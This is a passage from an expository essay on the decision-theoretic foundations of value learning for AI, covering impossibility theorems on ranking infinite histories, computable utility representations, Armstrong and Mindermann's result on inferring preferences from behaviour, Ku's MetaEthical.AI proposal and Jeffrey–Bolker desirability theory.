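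Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no real-valued function satisfies both principles, even if it can be discontinuous or uncomputable. We can prove this using gaps again, even if each generation can only flourish or suffer.

Let q₁, q₂, q₃, … be a list of all the fractions between 0 and 1, with no repeats. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let A(r) be the history in which generation n flourishes exactly when qₙ is less than r. Let B(r) be the same history with one more flourishing generation. By Pareto, B(r) has a higher utility than A(r), so there is a gap between the two utilities.

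If s is larger than r, every generation that flourishes in A(r) also flourishes in A(s), along with infinitely many others. If the extra generation in B(r) suffers in A(s), we can swap its welfare in B(r) with that of one of those others. A(s) is then better than B(r) by Pareto, so the gap for s lies entirely above the gap for r. Each real number between 0 and 1 therefore has its own gap, and each gap must contain a different fraction, but there are fewer fractions than real numbers between 0 and 1.

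Fred might still be able to rank the histories without giving them numbers. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings satisfying both principles exist. His proof starts with the comparisons that the principles settle, then uses the axiom of choice to extend them to a complete ranking. This axiom lets mathematicians pick one member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even if no rule describes the picks.

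Zame (2007) shows in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* that nobody can write down such a ranking and prove from the standard axioms of mathematics that it satisfies both principles. We can see why by picking two histories at random, tossing a fair coin for each generation, and asking how likely Fred is to prefer the first.

If there is a probability that Fred prefers the first of two random histories, it must be 0 or 1, by a theorem about random events that finite swaps cannot affect. He is equally likely to prefer the second, and he cannot prefer both, so both probabilities are 0 and almost all pairs tie. Some history H must then tie with almost every other. Suppose we change a random history only in whether its first generation flourishes. The changed history is just as random, so both versions almost certainly tie with H, and therefore with each other. But by Pareto, the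 version in which the first generation flourishes is better. The set of pairs in which Fred prefers the first history is therefore too irregular to have a probability, and mathematicians call such a set non-measurable.

Zame also argued that almost all pairs of histories would not be strictly ranked. Greinecker and Nielsen, in a correction also titled *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, show that this is wrong, because in some rankings almost no pairs tie. They confirm that Zame's other theorems are correct.

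Lauwers (2009), *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, gives a different proof, using a weaker version of Pareto that requires a strict improvement only when infinitely many generations gain. Any infinite list of dates defines two histories that switch between flourishing and suffering at each date, with one flourishing whenever the other suffers. Fred either prefers the second history or doesn't. Lauwers proves that, for every list, we can reverse this answer by removing some of the dates. A classification of lists with this property is another object that mathematicians cannot obtain without the axiom of choice or something like it.

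Lauwers recalls that Hermann Weyl compared such existence proofs to announcing that a treasure exists without saying where it is, and adds that in this case nobody will ever find it.

A numerical function becomes possible in some cases if Fred weakens Pareto further. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, require the function to assign a higher value only when no generation is worse off and all but finitely many are better off. They prove that a suitable function exists if and only if the possible welfare levels contain no sequence that is endless in both directions, like the integers. The levels 1, 2, 3, … are allowed, but the fractions between 0 and 1 are not, since they include …, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ….

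When the levels are 1, 2, 3, …, the function favours the history with fewer generations at level 1. If those numbers are equal and finite, it compares the numbers at level 2, and so on. But once some level occurs infinitely often, the function ignores all higher levels. It therefore gives the same value to a history in which every generation lives at level 1 and a history in which only every thousandth generation does and the rest live at level one million. Few people who care about future generations would accept this. The function is also discontinuous, so no program can compute it.

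These theorems limit what CEV could find. Suppose a program could work out how Fred would rank any two histories after reflection, even if it had to revise its answer several times before settling on the right one. The resulting ranking would be measurable, so by Zame's theorem Fred would have to give up impartiality, the Pareto principle or a complete ranking.

If he gave up completeness, he would still have useful rules. One is the overtaking criterion, which ranks one history above another if the first history's running total of welfare eventually stays ahead by more than some positive amount. It ranks a welfare of 2 in every generation above a welfare of 1 in every generation. But it doesn't rank 1, 0, 1, 0, … above or below 0, 1, 0, 1, …, because the lead keeps returning to zero.

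### Reasons to dismiss such values

Kosoy calls discontinuous utility functions strange and poorly motivated. In her review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, she doubts that we need uncomputable ones, and prefers to understand the simplest interesting case thoroughly before generalising. That is a sensible research strategy, but it isn't a reason for Fred to change his values.

Her other objection is that a person with a discontinuous utility function may have no best plan. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, first acting on day t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t, so waiting one more day is always better.

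If utility is continuous and there are only finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, some plan achieves the highest possible expected utility. To see why, take a series of plans whose expected utilities approach the upper limit for all plans. Infinitely many of them must start with the same action. Infinitely many of those must also prescribe the same next action in each situation that could arise, and so on. These shared instructions form a single plan that matches plans in the series for as long as we like. Continuity means that what happens after a long enough time hardly affects utility, so the combined plan must reach the limit that the others approach.

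In the example, the series of plans is to act on day 1, on day 2, on day 3 and so on. The payoffs approach 1, but the plans converge to never acting, which pays 0. Continuity rules out such a jump. Under the same condition, continuity also keeps utilities bounded, which removes de Blanc's problem.

It can also be impossible to learn to satisfy discontinuous values reliably. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), Yang, Littman and Carbin study goals written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "eventually" and "always". They prove that no learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after finitely many trials in an unknown environment unless success or failure is always settled within some fixed number of steps.

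For example, suppose Fred wants to catch a golden fish eventually. He can try two lakes for as long as he likes, but must then settle at one of them for good. Suppose one lake gives him a one-in-a-million chance each day, so he is certain to succeed eventually if he settles there, and the other gives him no chance. After a thousand days at each, he will probably have no idea which is which. A longer trial would help in this case, but the daily chance could always be smaller.

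These are good reasons for an engineer to prefer continuous goals, but weaker reasons to think that a reflective person would have only continuous values. For example, a parent can want a child to be safe for life without any guarantee of learning how to achieve it.

A discontinuous function can also have a best plan. In the button example, Fred can push the button today and get 10, the highest possible utility. The combined plan described above also works for the wish that humanity never die out. Suppose a series of plans gives humanity chances of surviving forever that approach 60 per cent. For any date, the combined plan matches plans arbitrarily far along in the series up to that date, so it gives humanity at least a 60 per cent chance of reaching it. Since this is true of every date, the chance of surviving forever is also at least 60 per cent.

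Even without a best plan, Fred can choose a good one. If he decides to act on day 100 in Wyeth and Hutter's example, he gets 0.99, and no other plan could give him as much as 0.01 more. But he might reconsider every morning and keep deciding to wait. To avoid this, he has to stick to his earlier decision, much as he could in the Allais case.

### Choosing without evaluating whole histories

An uncomputable utility function can therefore exist and still guide choices. To choose between two options, Fred only needs to know which has the higher expected utility, and he can often work that out without calculating the utility of any endless history.

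Suppose the risk that humanity dies out is 1/4 in the first century, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on. The chance that it survives forever is

(1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/9) × (1 − 1/16) × … = 1/2.

If Fred can halve the risk in the first century, this chance rises to 7/12. He has calculated the expected utility of both options exactly, although no program can compute his utility function on every history. He could also have seen which option was better without calculating, because lowering the risk in one century while the others stay the same must improve the chance of surviving them all.

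This would be harder for an AI that learned to judge its options only from the scores of past outcomes, because nobody could observe a complete endless history and score it. Such an AI would also need to reason about the future, as Fred does when he multiplies the chances of surviving each century. Even this isn't always enough, because the probability itself can be uncomputable, as in Kosoy's example based on a randomly chosen program. Some choices are still easy in such cases. If Fred can push the button today, he knows that this is worth 10 and that no other plan can be worth more, so he doesn't need to work out how likely he would be to push it later.

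## Deriving the function from a person's judgements

An AI that carried out CEV would have to work out Fred's utility function from his judgements, such as his preference for staying at home over a voyage with an even chance of success. If his judgements obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, a function exists, but the usual proof shows only that some voyage must be exactly as good as staying at home, without showing how to find that voyage. Lopez-Wild (2024), in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, proves that a program can find the function if the preferences meet a further condition.

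### Listing what is better and worse

A program cannot search for the voyage that Fred finds exactly as good as home, because no program can recognise exact ties in general. Lopez-Wild's condition therefore concerns only strict preferences.

It uses simple lotteries. A simple lottery has finitely many possible outcomes, all taken from a numbered list of simple histories, and its probabilities are fractions. If histories are endless strings of bits, the simple ones can be those that contain only zeros after some day. Lopez-Wild calls Fred's preferences "computable continuous" if, for any simple lottery, a program can list everything he considers strictly better than it and everything he considers strictly worse.

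There are too many endless histories to list one at a time, so each entry covers a group. For example, an entry might record that every history beginning with 0110 is better than the given lottery. An entry can also cover all the lotteries close to some simple one, where two lotteries are close if they give nearly the same probabilities to nearly the same histories. The definition also requires Fred's preferences to be continuous, which means that if he strictly prefers one lottery to another, he must still prefer it after a small enough change to either.

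To find the utility of staying at home, we again set drowning at 0 and becoming a navigator at 1. For any fraction q between 0 and 1, a voyage with probability q of success then has a utility of q. The program compares staying at home with all these voyages, spending a few steps on one comparison, then a few on the next, and returning to each repeatedly.

If staying at home has a utility of 0.6, the program will eventually find it listed as better than a voyage with a 59 per cent chance of success and worse than one with a 61 per cent chance. The utility must then be between 0.59 and 0.61, so the program can print 0.6 with a margin of error of 0.01 and halt. For a smaller margin, it waits for two closer results. This works even though the comparison with the 60 per cent voyage never produces a result.

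The same method works for outcomes worse than drowning. Suppose the loss of the whole village has a utility of −3, and the program tests whether it is below −2. It uses a lottery with a one-third chance of losing the village and a two-thirds chance of Fred becoming a navigator. If the loss had a utility of exactly −2, this lottery would be worth 0, the same as drowning. Fred prefers drowning, so the utility is below −2. With a one-fifth chance of losing the village, he prefers the lottery, so the utility is above −4.

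The program doesn't need separate questions for other histories. If an endless history has a utility below q, it is worse than some simple lottery whose utility is slightly below q, so the program will find it on that lottery's list. Lopez-Wild concludes that if Fred's preferences are complete, transitive and computable continuous, and satisfy the independence and continuity axioms, a program can compute a utility function that represents them. Even if no program could produce the lists, a program that could consult Fred's preferences directly could still compute the function.

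### What the condition excludes

Lopez-Wild's continuity requirement differs from the continuity axiom. Fred's utility is 10 if he ever pushes the button and −10 if he never does. This preference satisfies the axiom but is not continuous in Lopez-Wild's sense.

For example, a lottery with an even chance that Fred pushes the button on day 1 and an even chance that he never pushes it has an expected utility of 0. The all-zero history, in which he never pushes it, is worse than the lottery, so the list of worse things must include it, in an entry that covers, say, every history beginning with a million zeros. But in some of those histories Fred first pushes the button on day 1,000,001, and they are better than the lottery. Any entry that covers the all-zero history also covers some histories that are better than the lottery.

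The theorem therefore gives no independent reason to expect a reflective person to have a computable utility function. It assumes that the person's preferences are continuous, so anyone who thinks Fred might still care about the button after reflecting will reject that assumption.

Lopez-Wild's proof also assumes that utilities are bounded, which follows from continuity. Suppose Fred's utility is the number of happy lives, without limit. One chance in a million of a million happy lives is worth 1 to him, and so is one chance in a billion of a billion. As the chance shrinks, such lotteries approach a certainty of no happy lives, which is worth 0. Fred prefers an even chance of one happy life to that certainty, so continuity would require him to prefer it to any of these lotteries close enough to the certainty. But he prefers every one of these lotteries to the even chance, because he values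 each at 1 and the even chance at only 0.5.

Lopez-Wild also proves a partial converse, that a computable utility function always gives rise to computable continuous preferences if the set of outcomes is computably compact. A set of outcomes is computably compact if, whenever a program lists groups that together cover every outcome, another program can find a point in the list by which the groups already cover them all. Infinite strings of bits have this property, for the same reason that a program computing a utility needs to read only a limited number of bits. So if histories are infinite strings of bits and Fred's preferences obey the axioms, he has a computable utility function exactly when his preferences are computable continuous.

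Lopez-Wild leaves open whether the converse holds without computable compactness. It can't hold for every function, since the number of happy lives is easy to compute but gives discontinuous preferences. The proof seems to use compactness only to obtain an upper bound on the utility, so it may work for all bounded functions.

He also leaves open whether one can compute both utilities and probabilities from choices, as a computable version of Savage's theorem would require. Lopez-Wild's *Computable Qualitative Probability* deals with the probabilities alone. If a person's judgements about which events are more likely than others meet some conditions, a program can compute the probabilities that match those judgements.

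### Reflection that never finishes

A program that lists Fred's preferences can never remove an entry, but Fred can think something good for a thousand years and then discover an objection. If he never stops reflecting, V is the limit that his judgements approach, and he may never be able to say that a judgement is final.

Suppose Fred is judging codes of law for his island, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. He gives a history in which the islanders live under a code a utility of 1 if the code never contradicts itself. If it both requires and forbids some act, people will be guilty whatever they do, and he gives the history 0. He reflects by working through the consequences of each code, and considers a code good until he finds a contradiction. Write Vₜ(k) for his judgement of code k after t steps:

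Vₜ(k) = 0 if he has found a contradiction in code k within t steps, and 1 otherwise.

For each code, Fred changes his mind at most once, so his judgements always converge. But no program can compute the limit V. For any program M, we can write the code "Everyone must fish every day, but nobody may fish on day n if M halts after exactly n steps." This code contradicts itself if and only if M halts. A program that computed V to within 0.4 could therefore solve the halting problem.

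V is only limit computable, which means we can approach it by following Fred's reflection but can't tell when to stop. Fred is right about the code from the start if M never halts, but he never finds out that he is. If M halts after twelve million steps, he is wrong until then and right afterwards.

A program could list the bad codes, because a contradiction is permanent once Fred has found it, but no program could list all the good codes and only those, because that would require confirming that no contradiction will ever appear. So Fred's final preferences are not computably continuous, even though his judgement at every step is easy to compute.

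Continuity alone wouldn't make V computable. For example, V would still be uncomputable if the islanders could adopt code k only on day k and a good code added only 2⁻ᵏ to the utility.

For a single code, the answer is either 0 or 1, so one of two short programs prints it correctly, even if nobody knows which. But endless reflection can make even the utility of a single history uncomputable. Suppose Fred's island has an endless list of customs, and life at home starts with a utility of 1 and loses 2⁻ᵏ for each custom k that contradicts itself. After a thousand years Fred has found contradictions in customs 2 and 5, so his estimate is 1 − 1/4 − 1/32, or about 0.72. If he later finds one in custom 1, it will fall to about 0.22. His estimates can only fall, and they approach a definite number, but he has no guarantee of how close any of them is. If the customs include one for every program,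 like the codes above, a program that computed this number could again solve the halting problem.

We could avoid the problem by setting a deadline. If a program can simulate Fred's brain, it can also compute what he would think after exactly a thousand years of reflection. But the choice of a thousand years is arbitrary, and he might change his mind a year later.

Fred could also decide that a contradiction doesn't matter if nobody on the island could ever run into it. If the island will be habitable for only a million years, he would need to check only a million years' worth of rules. This seems reasonable for laws, and many other moral questions may also depend only on things that could affect someone. But a person who cares whether a principle is true, and not just whether it works in practice, might reject any limit on the search.

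### Different values behind the same behaviour

Lopez-Wild's procedure starts from preferences, but an AI observing Fred sees only what he does and says. To infer his preferences, it has to decide when he is pursuing what he wants and when he is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough to decide this.

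They describe a person as a pair of a reward function, which scores each possible action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and errors. A pair fits if the planner, given that reward function, produces exactly what the person does. To separate this problem from the ordinary difficulty of learning, they assume the AI already knows what the person would do in every situation.

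Any reward function at all then fits some planner. The proof takes one line, because we can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour anyway. For example, here are five ways to explain why Fred opens box A when the diamond is in box B:

| How Fred decides | What he values | Why he opens box A |
|---|---|---|
| He seeks what he values but can be mistaken | Having the diamond | He thinks the diamond is in A |
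| He seeks the opposite of what he values but can be mistaken | Not having the diamond | He thinks the diamond is in A |
| He ignores his values | Nothing | He just does |
| He takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Doing whatever he in fact does | Opening A has a reward of 1 |
| He takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Not doing what he in fact does | Opening A has a reward of −1 |

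An AI that accepted the explanation in the first row would give Fred box B, but one that accepted the second would make sure he never got the diamond. More observations wouldn't help, because all five explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. Asking Fred wouldn't help either. Saying that he wants the diamond is also behaviour, and someone who always acts against his own values might say the same.

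*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, compares this with two physical theories that make exactly the same predictions. No data could show which is right, but in practice we could use either one. With values, the choice matters because the AI would use them to decide what to do for Fred.

An AI can't fully protect against mistakes by choosing a cautious plan. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, for any plan, some reward function makes the plan at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake. For instance, if the AI has to give Fred one of two things, and either could be worth 1 or −1 to him, the worst mistake is to give him one worth −1 when the other is worth 1. That leaves him 2 worse off than the right choice would. If the AI tossed a coin instead, he would still be 1 worse off on average.

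When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, so the simplest explanation is the one with the shortest program. Suppose the shortest program for Fred's behaviour has a million bits. Any planner and reward function that fit him produce that behaviour when we run them, so the shortest program for the pair can't be much shorter than a million bits. But the last three explanations in the table need perhaps only a few hundred bits more than the million, so they are among the simplest that fit.

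The reversed explanation in the second row is almost as simple as the one in the first, because it only adds a minus sign to the planner and another to the reward function. So simplicity can't distinguish what Fred wants from its opposite.

These results depend on the programming language in which we measure complexity. One could design a language in which the right pair is written as a single symbol and every other pair takes a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a language that can express operations like reversing a sign in a short program. Anyone who deliberately designed a language to favour the right pair would also need to know that pair already.

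They also argue, but don't prove, that the right pair is more complex than the simplest ones. A pair that we would recognise as correct has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair also has to specify what counts as a bias. People given the Allais case disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The same behaviour is therefore compatible with many judgements about rationality, and choosing among them takes extra information.

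People still manage to understand one another, and often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others want and how they make mistakes, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation alone. An AI would need to start with "normative assumptions" of this kind. CEV can also use knowledge of Fred's brain. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems don't cover that knowledge, but someone still has to decide what in the brain counts as a value and what as an error.

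### Armstrong's synthesis

In his 2019 research agenda, Armstrong proposes looking for preferences in people's mental models. His reason, given in *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, is that an AI needs a theory of mind to infer what people want from what they do. People have one by instinct but find it hard to spell out, so the AI's designers have to put it in deliberately.

Armstrong starts with partial preferences, in which a person imagines situations that differ in one respect and prefers one of them. For example, Fred might be mending nets and wish he were at sea, without thinking about anything else that would change. Such preferences belong to processes inside the brain, which rules out some interpretations that fit Fred's behaviour. But Armstrong acknowledges that we choose to count them as preferences, and that no fact about the brain forces us to.

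To find more of Fred's preferences, the AI considers how he would answer short hypothetical questions. Armstrong avoids long ones because a persuasive story could create a new preference. The AI then groups similar preferences, extends each group to all possible worlds and adds the results, giving stronger preferences more weight. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes the result as a utility function over world-histories.

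Suppose being at sea has a weight of 3 for Fred, and being near his daughter has a weight of 4. If he can't have both, being near his daughter ranks higher. But Fred also wishes he were more adventurous. In Armstrong's scheme, this wish is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have, and it can change the other weights. If it raises the weight of being at sea to 5, then being at sea ranks higher.

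The result therefore depends on how we measure the weights. We could go by how strongly Fred feels about each thing, or by how much of one he would give up for the other, and the two methods might give different weights. Armstrong also gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, because people's concepts may not work there. That seems sensible for everyday decisions, but most possible histories are nothing like Fred's life, so his utility for them would depend mostly on the method of extending his preferences. Armstrong accepts that different reasonable choices would produce different functions. He wants an adequate one, and hopes that every reasonable choice would avoid disaster.

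Armstrong also doesn't try to find what Fred would value after long reflection. The function represents Fred's preferences at about one moment, including his wishes about how they should change, so if Fred is cruel and doesn't mind being cruel, the function will include his cruel preferences. Armstrong worries that if a person thought for a very long time, their values might drift, or change at random before settling. His approach avoids this problem, but even if it succeeded, it wouldn't show that the CEV hypothesis is true.

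*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the method to an imaginary robot that handles objects called rubes and bleggs. The robot answers hypothetical questions, such as whether it would rather have a rube on one spot of the floor or another, and each answer has a weight. The AI collects similar comparisons and combines them into a utility function. This example shows how the last steps could work, but simple formulas define the robot's preferences, and nobody knows how to find Fred's preferences in his brain.

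### Ku's construction

June Ku, a philosopher and programmer, tries to define the whole procedure in code. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) introduces a program that would take a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it, and produce a goal for an AI. The program assumes unlimited computation.

The program first searches for the decision algorithm that a brain implements, which includes the brain's beliefs, its preferences and its ways of choosing. The algorithm's steps have to match the brain's causal processes. If we translate a brain state into beliefs and preferences and then calculate the decision, we must get the same result as if we let the brain run and then translate what it does. Among the algorithms that match, Ku favours those that compress the brain's behaviour well and interpret the brain charitably, as coherent and good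 at getting what it wants.

Charity excludes the explanation that Fred always seeks the opposite of what he values, but not the explanation that he values doing whatever he does. Armstrong and Mindermann calculate that the second explanation makes a person perfectly rational, so by charity alone it would rank above the true one, in which Fred makes mistakes. To exclude it, Ku therefore depends on the requirement that the algorithm match the brain's causal processes. Whether that is enough depends on how the program divides the brain into states, and on how it balances a close match against charity and compression.

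The requirement to compress behaviour also makes the procedure uncomputable as it stands, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. A program can keep finding shorter descriptions, but in general it can't tell when it has found the shortest, so Kolmogorov complexity is only limit computable. Ku says this is the only uncomputable part she knows of and suggests a finite approximation. The rest should be computable, though she says its computational complexity may be "super-duper exponentially exponential".

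*New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, which Ku posted later in 2019, explains how the program would then idealise a person's values. The program would simulate every way the person could continue and combine the resulting utility functions. A continuation counts for more if it is more likely, if it better satisfies the person's own standards for deciding what to value, and if it distorts their values less. Ku defines a distortion as any change in values that doesn't come from applying those standards. For example, it would be a distortion if Fred gave up revenge because he was tired, but not if he gave it up because he thought hatred was a bad reason to act.

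A commenter objected that one person's bias may be another person's taste. Ku replied that the person's own standards determine which it is, and that the program doesn't need to specify those standards in advance. This reply works only if Fred's standards are definite enough to classify most changes. In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021), another commenter doubted that they are, arguing that people's fundamental norms leave their moral views very underdetermined, and that competition for status has a big influence on them.

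Ku replied that her theory follows only correct reasoning from a person's norms and so avoids such influences. She contrasted it with a proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, which simulates the entire person, including their biases. But Ku's own program also simulates people, because she had concluded that the brain was too messy to extract its standards directly. Her proposal can avoid these people's biases only if it weights the simulations correctly.

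Another participant questioned whether a brain has one best interpretation. A being that could predict every particle in Fred's brain would not need to describe him in terms of beliefs and desires. The participant suggested telling such a being to "model me according to my own standards". Ku thinks beliefs and desires are real features of physical systems that play the right role, so the being would miss something by leaving them out. But her program has to define that role exactly, and other philosophers might define it differently.

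As of July 2026, the list of Ku's forum posts showed nothing newer on the project than the 2021 talk. The published outline also needs a utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, but a commenter noticed that it only ranks outcomes, so it doesn't determine whether a middling outcome is better than an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku agreed that she would probably have to rank lotteries instead. The same commenter pointed out that the distances between outcomes in her method for combining values change if we count two similar outcomes as one. Ku replied that the initial version assumes that something else, such as the AI's model of the world, has already settled what the outcomes are.

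## Valuing propositions instead of complete histories

Fred compares propositions like going to sea, staying near his daughter and losing the village, each of which could come true in countless ways. He never compares complete histories. In the 1960s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a theory of decision on such comparisons, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved its main theorem. In their theory a person has a probability and a value for each proposition, without having to value complete histories first.

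### Desirability

A proposition is anything that can be true or false, such as "Fred goes for a swim". Jeffrey calls its value its desirability, which is roughly how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true. If A and B can't both be true, then

Des(A or B) = [P(A) × Des(A) + P(B) × Des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

This is the average of the two desirabilities, weighted by how likely A and B are.

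Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of Fred, who thinks there is a 19 per cent chance that he will swim without getting cramp, worth 10, and a 1 per cent chance that he will swim and get cramp, worth −20. The desirability of a swim is then (0.19 × 10 − 0.01 × 20) / 0.20 = 8.5.

The −20 is also an average. If Fred gets cramp, there might be a one-in-ten chance that he drowns, which is worth −200, and otherwise he recovers, which is worth 0. We could then divide drowning according to who would look after his daughter. Bolker assumes that every possible proposition can be divided into more specific ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy justifies this by pointing out that we can always add how some coin would land if someone tossed it. On this assumption there is no most specific proposition, so Fred assigns no desirability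 to any complete history.

Fred's preferences between propositions must be complete and transitive, and continuous in a sense that suits propositions. They must also satisfy two axioms called averaging and impartiality.

Averaging means that when A and B can't both be true, "A or B" ranks strictly between them if Fred prefers A to B, and is just as good as either if he finds them equally good. This is much weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which covers mixtures of A and B with any odds. Averaging uses only the probabilities that Fred actually gives to A and B, so he never has to imagine a coin toss that decides tomorrow's weather. According to Broome, Jeffrey saw this as the theory's main advantage. Averaging also doesn't directly conflict with the popular choices in the Allais case.

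Impartiality concerns a test of whether two propositions are equally likely. Suppose Fred will find at most one thing on the beach. A blue shell and a white shell are both worth 0 to him, and a pearl is worth 10. He gives the blue shell a 10 per cent chance, the white shell 30 per cent and the pearl 10 per cent. "A blue shell or a pearl" is then worth 5, because the pearl accounts for half of the combined probability. "A white shell or a pearl" is worth only 2.5, because the pearl accounts for a quarter. These two propositions would be equally good only if the shells were equally likely. Impartiality requires this test to give the same result whatever we use in place of the pearl. Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it", though Broome points out that Savage's theory relies on a similar one.

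Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, presents the resulting theorem. If Fred's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a probability P and another quantity, which we can call value, such that

Des(A) = value(A) / P(A).

Both quantities add up over mutually exclusive propositions. In the swimming example, the two cases have values of 1.9 and −0.2, so the swim has a value of 1.7. Dividing that by the swim's probability of 0.2 gives 8.5 again.

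Bolker's later paper *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* explains why averaging isn't enough. For any number x, the quantity x × P(A) − value(A) is zero exactly when x is the desirability of A. Averaging and some continuity assumptions guarantee a family of additive quantities, one for each x, whose zeros give Fred's ranking in this way. But only impartiality guarantees that we can build the whole family from two quantities, P and value. Without it, Fred's ranking might not come from any combination of probabilities and desirabilities.

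### One ranking, two sets of beliefs

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem fixes a utility function up to its scale and zero point. Bolker's theorem fixes much less, because we can often change Fred's probabilities and desirabilities together without changing his preferences. Each desirability Des then becomes (a × Des + b) / (c × Des + d), where a, b, c and d are suitable constants.

For example, suppose Fred is equally happy to stay at home or to sail, and no proposition is worth less than −1 to him. Multiplying each probability by 1 + Des/2, and dividing each desirability by the same number, gives a second description of the same preferences:

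| Proposition | Probability (first) | Desirability (first) | Probability (second) | Desirability (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fred stays at home | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Fred sails into a storm | 30% | −1 | 15% | −2 |
| Fred sails in calm weather | 20% | 1.5 | 35% | 0.86 |

In the first description, Fred thinks a voyage has a 60 per cent chance of meeting a storm and dislikes storms moderately. In the second, he thinks the chance is 30 per cent and dislikes storms twice as much. Sailing has an overall desirability of 0 in both.

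As long as Fred makes his own choices, it doesn't matter which description is right. They rank every pair of propositions the same way, and will still do so after he learns that some proposition is true. But CEV is based on what he would want if he knew more, so the AI might replace his beliefs with better ones. Suppose the better estimate of the chance of a storm is 50 per cent. Sailing is then worth 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 on the first description, so Fred should sail, but about −0.57 on the second, so he should stay at home.

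The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to remove the ambiguity. James Joyce adds conditions on the person's judgments of which propositions are more likely than others, and Richard Bradley adds conditional propositions of the form "if A, then B". Joyce's approach seems natural for CEV, since an AI that extrapolates Fred has to work out what he believes anyway.

Broome describes a case in which the ambiguity disappears by itself. If desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, c must be zero to keep c × Des + d positive for every proposition, so only the scale and zero point are free. Jeffrey's theory permits such preferences because it doesn't let us choose the probabilities of ever better outcomes, as we would to construct the St Petersburg gamble. But every proposition must have a finite value. If Fred thought that someone might offer him the St Petersburg gamble, accepting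 it would have infinite value and his preferences would violate the axioms.

### Good news and good choices

Jeffrey's theory measures how welcome a piece of news would be, and critics argue that this is the wrong basis for choosing. Broome's example is a game against a twin who thinks much as you do. You each get 5 if you both act nicely and 1 if you both act nastily. If only one of you acts nastily, that one gets 7 and the other gets 0. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that your twin does whatever you do. Acting nicely then has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and acting nastily has a desirability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But your choice has no effect on your twin, and whatever your twin does, you get more by acting nastily.

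Broome thinks this may be a good objection to using the theory for decisions, but not for valuation, since you would be right to be pleased to learn that you were going to act nicely. An AI could therefore take Fred's desirabilities from Jeffrey's theory but choose by a different rule, based on what its actions cause. It would then need his desirabilities for quite detailed propositions. In the game, it would need the desirability of each of the four combinations, since the desirability of "I act nicely" already includes the misleading evidence about the twin.

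### Why propositions may suit people better

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function, even approximately. He finds it much easier to believe that they have "expectations on propositions", and thinks something like this could even be true of neurons. He doubts that people's actual expectations satisfy Jeffrey's axioms.

His main reason is that a person can have beliefs about anything he can think about. Fred infers both tables and quarks from his experience, and neither has to come first. If he values having friends, "Fred has friends" can have a desirability even though he doesn't know how to identify friends in a list of particles. When he learns that his friends are made of particles, he learns another proposition, and he can revise his desirabilities without translating them all into physics.

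People often think in terms of outcomes, but this habit fits Jeffrey's theory as well as it fits a utility function. When Fred considers a voyage, he imagines what might happen, how likely it is and how good it would be. Each outcome he imagines is something like "the boat sinks near the island", which leaves almost everything else open.

Kosoy raises a more serious objection. She thinks a complete theory would have to specify the language in which an agent forms its propositions and how observations change their desirability, and include a proof that the result gives useful guidance. Fred can use Jeffrey's axioms to check whether a set of desirabilities is consistent, but not to work out how much a friendship is worth once he has learned what friends are made of.

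### Updating without valuing a whole history

The button example shows what an agent gains by valuing propositions. Fred gets 10 if someone ever pushes the button and −10 otherwise. No program can compute this payoff for every endless history, but Fred may still be able to calculate the desirability of everything he could learn.

Suppose Ann controls the button and Fred can only watch. He thinks there is a 1/2 chance that she never pushes it, a 1/4 chance that she first pushes it on day 1, a 1/8 chance that she does so on day 2, and in general a chance of 2⁻⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ for day t. After n days without a push, the remaining days have a total probability of 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, and "never" still has 1/2. The chance that Ann will push the button is therefore

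2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ / (1/2 + 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾) = 1/(1 + 2ⁿ),

and Fred's expected utility is 20/(1 + 2ⁿ) − 10.

| Days without a push | Chance that Ann ever pushes the button | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |

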